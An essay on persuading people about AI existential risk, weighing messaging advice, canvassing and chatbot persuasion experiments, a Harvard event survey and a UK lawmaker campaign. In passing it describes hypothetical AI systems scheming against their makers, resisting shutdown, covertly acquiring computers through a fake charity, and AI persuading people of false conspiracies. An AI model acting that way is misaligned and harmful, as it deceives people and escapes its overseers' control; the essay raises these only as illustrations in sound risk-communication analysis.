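The audience at the Harvard event on the book heard the blunt case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their risk estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and no other group heard a milder talk for comparison.

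The Center for AI Safety advises people to avoid hyperbole, admit uncertainty and offer some hope, because listeners who are frightened and have nothing they can do feel hopeless. It cites no experiments for this. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues offers some support, because the messages about existential risk did worst, but it compared topics rather than degrees of candor.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Soares says that by cowardice he means what people say, not how they say it. He objects when someone who expects a disaster talks about "tail risks", or says that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Another commenter adds that people hear this argument from all kinds of cranks and have learned to ignore it.

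In the replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter called Buck agrees that nobody should sound ashamed of their view, but he finds it annoying when people treat a contested claim as obvious. Listeners start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they no longer feel free to say "Actually, that's not obvious to me." Buck suggests stating the worry plainly while saying which parts are harder to accept. Soares replies that he doesn't want anyone to pretend or condescend.

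He does suggest asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates don't. That is a good question if it's asked with real curiosity, and Ben may have an answer, but it will end the conversation if it's asked as a put-down.

Anna doesn't believe that everyone will die, so she can be candid without saying it. She could say, "I think there's about a one in eleven chance that this ends in catastrophe. I could be wrong, but I don't think anyone should be taking that chance." Another reader of Soares's post noticed that his examples of brave statements mostly use "I", while the timid ones use phrases like "we can all agree". By starting with "I think", Anna tells Ben where she stands and leaves him free to disagree.

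### Plain words and missing steps

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim you want to make. García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people whose explanations fail have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more.

Suppose Anna says that an AI might scheme against its makers, and Ben pictures an evil robot. She goes back a step and says that an AI could have a goal its makers never intended. Ben still doesn't see how, since he assumes programmers know what they wrote. Anna goes back another step and explains that programmers don't write an AI's abilities by hand, but adjust the AI repeatedly until it scores well on what they measure. Ben has worked in an office and knows what people do when a bonus depends on a score, so he understands this, and Anna can work forward again to her original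 claim. She can also go back too far. A machine learning researcher who has to sit through an explanation of training will suspect that Anna doesn't know who she is talking to.

Jargon adds steps without anyone noticing. "Alignment" makes most people think of car wheels, and a listener who is too polite to ask what it means will miss everything built on it. The advice in Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* and in its longer guide is to replace such words with everyday ones. This usually works, but each replacement changes the meaning a little:

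| Jargon | Everyday version | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Keeping AI under human control | People might control an AI that doesn't share their goals, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect |
| Existential risk | Human extinction | Futures in which people survive but never regain control |
| Superintelligence | Very advanced AI | How advanced: better than a good lawyer, or better than everyone at everything |

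The losses from using the simple word don't matter in the first five minutes, but Anna should explain the difference once Ben raises an objection that depends on it.

García Martínez likes the phrase "AI is grown, not built", which she takes from *The Compendium*, a long statement of the case for AI risk. Lawmakers can remember it and repeat it to colleagues, and so can skeptics. For example, Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), an article against the doomsayers, lists a version of it as the first core argument of Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

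The phrase "grown, not made" sums up the emergence view well, and inspecting a language model's insides reveals little about how it works. Dario Amodei guessed in a podcast that people understand maybe 3% of it. But Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about such metaphors because we do know a lot. Engineers know that they train the model to predict the next word, and that training works by adjusting a huge number of settings, each rather like the temperature knob in a shower. When a model's makers publish their data, we also know what it learned from.

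"Grown" also suggests something alive that follows its own nature, which assumes part of what Anna has to show. And something can be grown without being dangerous, like the dogs bred by people who knew nothing about genes. It would be more accurate to say "Engineers choose how an AI learns, but not everything it learns." This is less catchy, but Ben would find it harder to dispute.

### Stories and examples

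The advice to be concrete is nearly universal, and *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong form of it. Some participants told an AI system about their lives, then spent six or seven minutes writing a story with it about how an event would affect them. The system wrote an opening based on their answers and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Others either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

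Neither subject was AI risk. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, which in the story had caused a 14-month wait for a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the problem felt and how much people supported action on it. These are the effects of writing a personal story, in standard deviations:

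| Effect on | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 would take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile. Both experiments made the problem feel closer by nearly the same amount, but only the satellite story changed opinions much. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firm views on science funding and few on satellites. In the funding experiment, participants who knew the subject better hardly changed their opinions.

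If AI risk works the same way, a personal story might move someone who has never thought about it but have little effect on Ben, who has. This is a guess, because the subjects were different and the researchers asked their questions right after the writing.

Details can also backfire. Some participants said the 14-month wait made the problem real to them, but others said they didn't believe that detail. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI taking over the world would presumably meet more disbelief.

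Ben would have a point, because every detail makes a story less likely even as it makes it more vivid. Say Anna describes an AI that rents computers in Iceland, pays for them through a fake charity and does it all within a year. If each detail has an even chance of being right, the whole story is only one eighth as likely as the general claim that an AI gets hold of computers somehow:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

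The story shows what the claim means, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Anna should say so before she tells it, or Ben may reject the charity and think he has answered the argument.

Anna can also let Ben supply the details. Participants in the satellite experiment often discovered how much they relied on satellites, for card payments among other things. She could ask him which decisions software already makes at his company, who would notice if it made them badly, and how soon. He won't invent details he finds ridiculous. She may also learn something from his answers, such as that someone would notice within the hour.

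Researchers seem to want a different kind of concreteness. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* in 2022, Vael Gates, who ran the interviews with 97 researchers, and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 machine learning researchers. The participants rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best. Two pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which many effective altruists admired, did worst. Participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and more material by AI researchers.

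This was a small pilot, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. Everyone read the pieces in the same order and saw who wrote them, so order and reputation may have affected the scores. Gates's own talk, one of the eight pieces, scored near the top. The ratings measured whether people enjoyed and agreed with a piece, not whether it changed their estimate of the risk. One reader pointed out that the least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. For empirical evidence, Anna can now give a researcher METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

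### When does framing mislead?

Anna can't avoid framing, because she has to put something first. Her framing is misleading when it leaves Ben with a false belief about the facts or about what she thinks.

She can start with biased algorithms if she cares about them, as long as she goes on to say what worries her most. If she lets Ben believe that bias is her main concern, she has deceived him, even if everything she said was true. She would also deceive him by showing him the list of signatories without mentioning LeCun, or by calling the risk "small but serious" when she puts it at 9%. García Martínez tells campaigners that concealing a belief that humanity could die out helps nobody, and Samin is just as strict about honesty.

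Trippenbach and colleagues propose winning people over with worries about jobs and children, then using that support to get rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This is harder to judge. Suppose a father signs a petition to protect children from chatbots. If the resulting law does protect them, he has what he asked for, whatever else the organizers hoped to achieve. But the organizers have used him if the law mostly restricts the training of giant models and does little for children.

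Anna can check her framing by imagining Ben using similar framing on her. Suppose he opened with LeCun's Turing Award, told a charming story about a harmless robot, and never mentioned that he expected most people's jobs to disappear. If she would feel misled when she found out, she shouldn't do the equivalent to him.

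## Do such conversations change minds?

Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of one-on-one conversations about AI risk. Researchers have run such trials on other subjects, but two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about why conversations change minds. One group credits listening and personal stories, and the other facts that answer the person's own reasons.

### Stories on the doorstep

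Deep canvassing is a doorstep conversation in which the canvasser listens without judging and both people talk about their own experiences. It lasts about ten minutes, which is long for a campaign conversation. In May 2015 the journal *Science* retracted an early canvassing study by LaCour and Green. PBS reports that LaCour denied the claims against him but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed.

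Broockman and Kalla then tested the approach in Miami (*Durably reducing transphobia*, 2016). Canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to compare it with what transgender people go through. With a comparison group, canvassers talked about recycling instead. Without that group, the researchers would have had to compare people who open the door to strangers with people who don't, and the two may differ in other ways.

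The 501 people who came to the door, across the two groups, received online surveys from three days to three months later. The surveys looked like a general opinion poll, with a few questions about transgender people among dozens of others, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please the canvasser. The conversations made people about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there after three months. The overall effect was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 56th percentile.

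Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tried to find out which part of the conversation changed minds. Before the 2018 elections, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about immigrants living in the country without permission. One group got the full conversation, in which canvassers made arguments, told stories about immigrants they knew, and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. A second group got the same conversation without the stories, and a third got a one-minute chat about something else.

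The full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. Arguments alone shifted them by 0.02, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Even the larger effect is small. On average, voters who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the immigrant-friendly policies in the survey, compared with 29% among those who had the unrelated chat.

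The full conversation also lasted 11 minutes on average and the shorter version only 5, so the extra time might have made the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this, because longer conversations did no better in another of their experiments. In that experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, some canvassers showed voters a video of other people's stories without exchanging personal stories with them. This worked as well as doing both, so the voter may not need to tell a story. The title of their later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (2023), credits "perspective-getting", which means hearing what someone in the other group has experienced.

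AI risk has no obvious equivalent, because nobody has lived through an AI takeover and can tell Ben about it. Anna could tell him how she came to worry, and he might feel more warmly toward people who worry about AI, but her story wouldn't explain how an AI could take control of a data center.

Using stories also raises a question of honesty. Kalla and Broockman cite research suggesting that stories persuade partly because people absorbed in them are less critical, and because a story is harder to argue with than a claim. That is a drawback if the aim is for Ben to reach an accurate belief. The listening half of the method doesn't have this problem. People resist changing their minds partly because it means admitting a mistake, and a listener who doesn't judge them makes that less painful.

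### Facts from a chatbot

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory described it to an AI and gave their evidence for it. The AI then argued against the theory by addressing that evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, many times the effects of doorstep conversations.

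An AI differs from a human debater in many ways, any of which might explain this. It is patient, may seem neutral, and can write a lot very quickly. So Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 1,290 people and changed one feature at a time. Participants rated how sure they were of their theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 82 on average.

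| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. The others may also differ slightly from the standard, but the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points.

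In a second experiment, participants' belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation with the AI and by 11.8 after a single message that answered their reasons. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The back-and-forth may add something, but the single message achieved most of the effect.

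These drops are impressive for a conversation of a few minutes, but few people gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 16.5% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation. Costello and colleagues took the second rating right after the conversation, so these two experiments don't show how long the change lasted.

People may accept such corrections from a human expert as readily as from a machine, even if losing an argument to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people talk to the same AI, but told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. This made no significant difference to how much people's beliefs changed. Of those told to expect an expert, 45% later wrote comments that clearly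 described a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that a human with the same facts and calm manner should do equally well, but they doubt that most people could gather so many facts. Someone debating conspiracy theories in general would need to know about moon landings, vaccines and assassinations. Anna has an easier job because she only needs to know about one subject.

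### Listening or facts?

The results seem to conflict. Arguments without stories had no detectable effect in door-to-door canvassing. But when Costello and his colleagues stopped the AI from using facts, it was much less persuasive, even though it told far more stories and appealed more to empathy.

This is partly because the researchers were trying to change different things. The canvassers wanted voters to feel differently about a group of people and support different policies. Someone can dislike immigrants without holding any particular false belief about them that evidence could correct. A conspiracy theory, however, is a claim about what happened, so evidence can count directly against it.

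The arguments also differed. The canvassers answered common misconceptions and made a prepared case, whereas the AI asked each person for their reasons and then answered those. Its method therefore includes a kind of listening, even though the researchers attribute its effect to the facts. Anna's questions would likewise help her find out which facts Ben needs.

The effect sizes aren't directly comparable either. Kalla and Broockman's average includes surveys taken months later and people who shut the door after a few seconds. The chatbot studies surveyed people who had finished the conversation, and did so immediately afterward.

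Ben's doubt about AI is closer to a factual belief than to a prejudice, so the chatbot results are probably the better guide for Anna. But she shouldn't expect effects as large, because well-informed people still disagree about AI risk, while the evidence against many popular conspiracy theories is overwhelming. Boissin and her colleagues also found that belief in other claims most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. And Ben could fairly ask why Anna assumes that he is the one who is mistaken, since someone could just as easily set up the experiment to talk her out of her 9%.

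### Does winning the argument show who is right?

An experiment from January 2026 did something similar. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chance then decided whether an AI argued against the theory or for it. As the title says, the AI could also persuade people that such theories were true. (Participants later had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected whatever false claims it had made.)

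AI can also beat people at persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions for ten minutes, with each other or with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some debaters also received a few personal details about their opponent, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details and the two debaters weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64% of the time. Without the details it did about as well as a human, and human debaters didn't clearly benefit from having them. The human debaters were ordinary people, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done against professionals.

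If the same machine can win people over to a true claim or a false one, then winning them over tells us very little about whether the claim is true. Suppose Clara, who puts AI risk at 5%, hears that Anna has talked Ben round. Clara thinks Anna is a good talker who would persuade 60% of people if she were right about AI and 50% if she were wrong. Clara's new estimate should be:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.059, or 5.9%

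So the news should hardly change Clara's estimate. If Anna were skilled enough to persuade people equally often whether she was right or wrong, the estimate should stay at exactly 5%. Ben is better placed to judge because he heard the arguments, but he should identify which of Anna's facts changed his own estimate and look them up.

Salvi and colleagues also found that people tended to finish a debate closer to the side they had argued for, even though the researchers had assigned that side at random. The exception was debates against GPT-4 when it had personal details about them. If defending a position for ten minutes strengthens someone's belief in it, Anna could make Ben more skeptical by asking him to justify his doubt. This is another reason to ask him what he expects to happen instead.

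### An hour at Harvard

The evidence on AI risk itself is much weaker. The most detailed before-and-after figures come from the Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who had collected counterarguments from colleagues, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and Soares also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%.

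Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% gave the same answer both times, 29 people raised their estimates, and 6 lowered them. The average rose by only about 6 points. The median, which is the answer of the person in the middle, jumped by 20 points because the survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number. A few people moving from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range were enough to move the median with them.

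People who had already heard more about the subject changed less. Scores rose by an average of 12 points among those who had heard a little, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. The average fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, but that figure means very little because only two of them changed their answers.

The knowledgeable people may have moved less because they had already heard the arguments and raised their estimates. If so, they should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, but the two groups started at about the same level. A skeptic could conclude that the arguments look better the first time you hear them. But newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most newcomers, so the comparison can't settle why the knowledgeable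 people moved less.

The event had no control group. The survey was anonymous, but everyone had just spent an hour with the speaker, and some may have raised their answers because they could tell what he hoped to hear. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results overstate how persuasive the event was. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped evaluate his own talk. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

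People taking the survey were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the real danger is small.

Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most. That may not be a good sign, because the subject is difficult and an hour of good questions could reasonably have left them less sure.

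### What does a signature mean?

By May 2025, one in three UK lawmakers briefed by García Martínez and her colleagues at ControlAI had publicly supported the group's campaign. People had told her at the start that no lawmaker would sign a statement that mentioned extinction. She knows that politicians are polite, so she relies less on their compliments than on what they do afterward, such as introducing her to a colleague or offering to host an event.

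In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author give a later count. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters had signed. Both writers disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

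The rise from one in three to nearly one in two doesn't show that the briefings got better. The earlier figure covers everyone ControlAI met, while the later one leaves out people who already supported the campaign. News about AI also became more alarming in the meantime, and a lawmaker takes less of a risk by signing a list that already has a hundred colleagues' names on it.

Conversations did not produce all 125 signatures. If 48.5% of 160 meetings each led to one signature, they would account for only about 78. Some lawmakers signed by email or before their meeting began, and between five and ten signed after members of the public wrote to them.

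A lawmaker can also sign the statement without thinking AI risk is high. It first says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads *have stated* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Someone who puts AI risk at 0.1% but distrusts technology companies or worries about hostile states could sign it.

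Some lawmakers did more than sign a statement. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. A supporter of the campaign drafted it with ControlAI's help, and at least two other signatories were among its 11 co-sponsors. Proposing an amendment takes more work than signing and can draw awkward questions from colleagues. But these MPs may have been sympathetic before anyone briefed them.

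lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find that it signed up lawmakers unusually fast. One campaign for a climate and nature law gained about 45 lawmakers a year, and ControlAI's rate works out at about 94. This is useful for a donor who wants signatures, but it doesn't tell us what the lawmakers believe.

ControlAI could find out more with little effort. It could list the lawmakers it hasn't met, invite a random half of them this year and the rest next year, and compare what the two groups say in Parliament about AI before the second group is invited. The parliamentary record is public and searchable, and lawmakers speaking there have no reason to feign agreement out of politeness to a visitor.

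### Five months later

Vael Gates is one of the few people who have followed up on such conversations to see whether they changed minds. In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews with 97 AI researchers, Gates emailed 86 of them and got replies from 82. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

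The long delay and high response rate make this better evidence than a survey taken as people leave a lecture. But the question allowed only a yes or a no, so the answers don't show which way people's beliefs changed. A researcher who came away thinking the case for AI risk was weaker than they had thought could also have said yes.

The detailed figures make this a real possibility. Of the people who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Those in the second group may have gradually been persuaded, or they may have found the conversation interesting and kept thinking about their objections.

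Researchers who expressed interest during the interview were no more likely to act later. Thirteen had told Gates they might be interested in working on alignment. Eleven of them answered the later question about new actions, and none had done anything new. The 12 people who reported something new had either turned down the idea of working on alignment or given no answer about it. So if Ben says at the end of the evening that he will definitely look into this, Anna shouldn't read too much into it.

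Gates had no control group either. Researchers who were never interviewed may also have been thinking more about AI by July 2022. Interviewees may also have felt that saying the conversation had done nothing would be unkind to the interviewer.

### What reading does

Researchers have run controlled experiments on reading about AI risk, which is easier to study than talking about it. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, reading headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of the danger. The control group read nothing, so part of the rise could come from having just seen the word "extinction". Field's short texts had no clear effect on machine learning researchers.

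Participants in both studies answered questions right after reading, and the unease a headline causes may fade within hours. The main advantage of a conversation over a headline or an essay is that you can find out whether the other person has a different objection from the one you're addressing.

### Who changes their mind?

The skeptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views in eight weeks, while the Harvard audience's average rose by 6 points in an evening. If both results are right, the audience must matter more than the time spent.

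That makes sense, because an argument is new evidence only the first time someone hears it. Someone who has never considered that an AI might resist being switched off so that it can pursue some other goal can reasonably raise their estimate of the risk when they hear this argument. If they hear it again from someone else, they learn only that another person believes it. The forecasters had already heard most of these arguments.

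The chatbot experiments are more hopeful about committed skeptics. In the second of the 2026 experiments, neither the number of counterarguments people had already met nor the strength of their belief made a detectable difference to how much they changed their minds. Their opinion of those counterarguments did seem to matter, since people who remembered them as weak changed their minds less. Costello and colleagues found this last pattern after the fact, and the statistical support for it is thin, but it fits the forecasters' case well.

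In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who described themselves as open to evidence against their beliefs also changed their views more. But less open-minded people still moved by about 12 points, which is a reason for Anna not to dismiss anyone as closed-minded.

So a conversation seems most likely to change the mind of someone who is new to the subject, has no firm view and is willing to listen. The newcomers at Harvard and most of the lawmakers fit at least part of that description. A conversation can probably also help a skeptic whose doubt depends on a factual mistake, such as believing that AI has barely improved since 2023. Someone who already knows the facts and distrusts long arguments is unlikely to change their mind much in one evening, which may be reasonable.

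Newcomers are the most likely to change their minds, but also the least able to tell whether they should. They can't easily spot what Anna has left out. If Ben had spoken to them first and argued that intelligence doesn't bring power, he might have changed their minds just as easily in the other direction. Nobody has measured whether he would either, because the events, briefings and interviews above all set out the case for worry.

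### The trial that is missing

Such a trial could copy the design Broockman and Kalla used in Miami. Researchers would invite people to take a long series of surveys on many subjects, including a few questions about AI. They would use the answers to select skeptics, without telling anyone that this was the purpose. These skeptics would be a more representative sample than people who volunteer to talk about AI.

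The first survey should ask for an estimate of each of the four steps as well as the total, and let people type in a number. The lowest option in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so if Ben had tripled his 0.18% estimate, his answer would have stayed the same.

Each person would then be assigned at random to one of four groups. In the first, a trained interviewer asks questions until the person's underlying belief is clear, then responds to it. In the second, the interviewer gives a standard talk of the same length, which would show whether the questions add anything. In the third, the conversation is about something unrelated, such as recycling. In the fourth, the interviewer questions people as carefully as in the first, then makes the best case against worrying about AI.

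The surveys would continue for at least six months, and someone with no visible connection to the conversations should send them. People who are concerned about AI risk should go through the same trial, because they could be the ones who need to change their minds.

The main obstacle is the number of people it would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size, measured in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.5, like those in the chatbot experiments, that is 64 people. For one of 0.08, like the one on the doorstep, it is:

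16 / (0.08 × 0.08) = 2,500

Four groups of that size would need 10,000 conversations. At an hour each, that is about five years of full-time work for one person, or a few weeks for a large team. AI could hold the conversations for much less money, and Boissin and her colleagues found no sign that people respond differently when they think a human is speaking. But people may respond differently when an AI is warning them about AI, so researchers would have to check this first.

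If the worried case and the skeptical case changed people's estimates by the same amount, the trial would show that good conversations are persuasive, but not that they bring people closer to the truth. To test that, the surveys could also ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as how long a task AI will be able to finish or whether a company will report that its AI agents broke into another firm's systems. Researchers could score these forecasts to see which group had learned something about AI, though a better score on short-term forecasts wouldn't prove that someone's estimate of AI risk is right.
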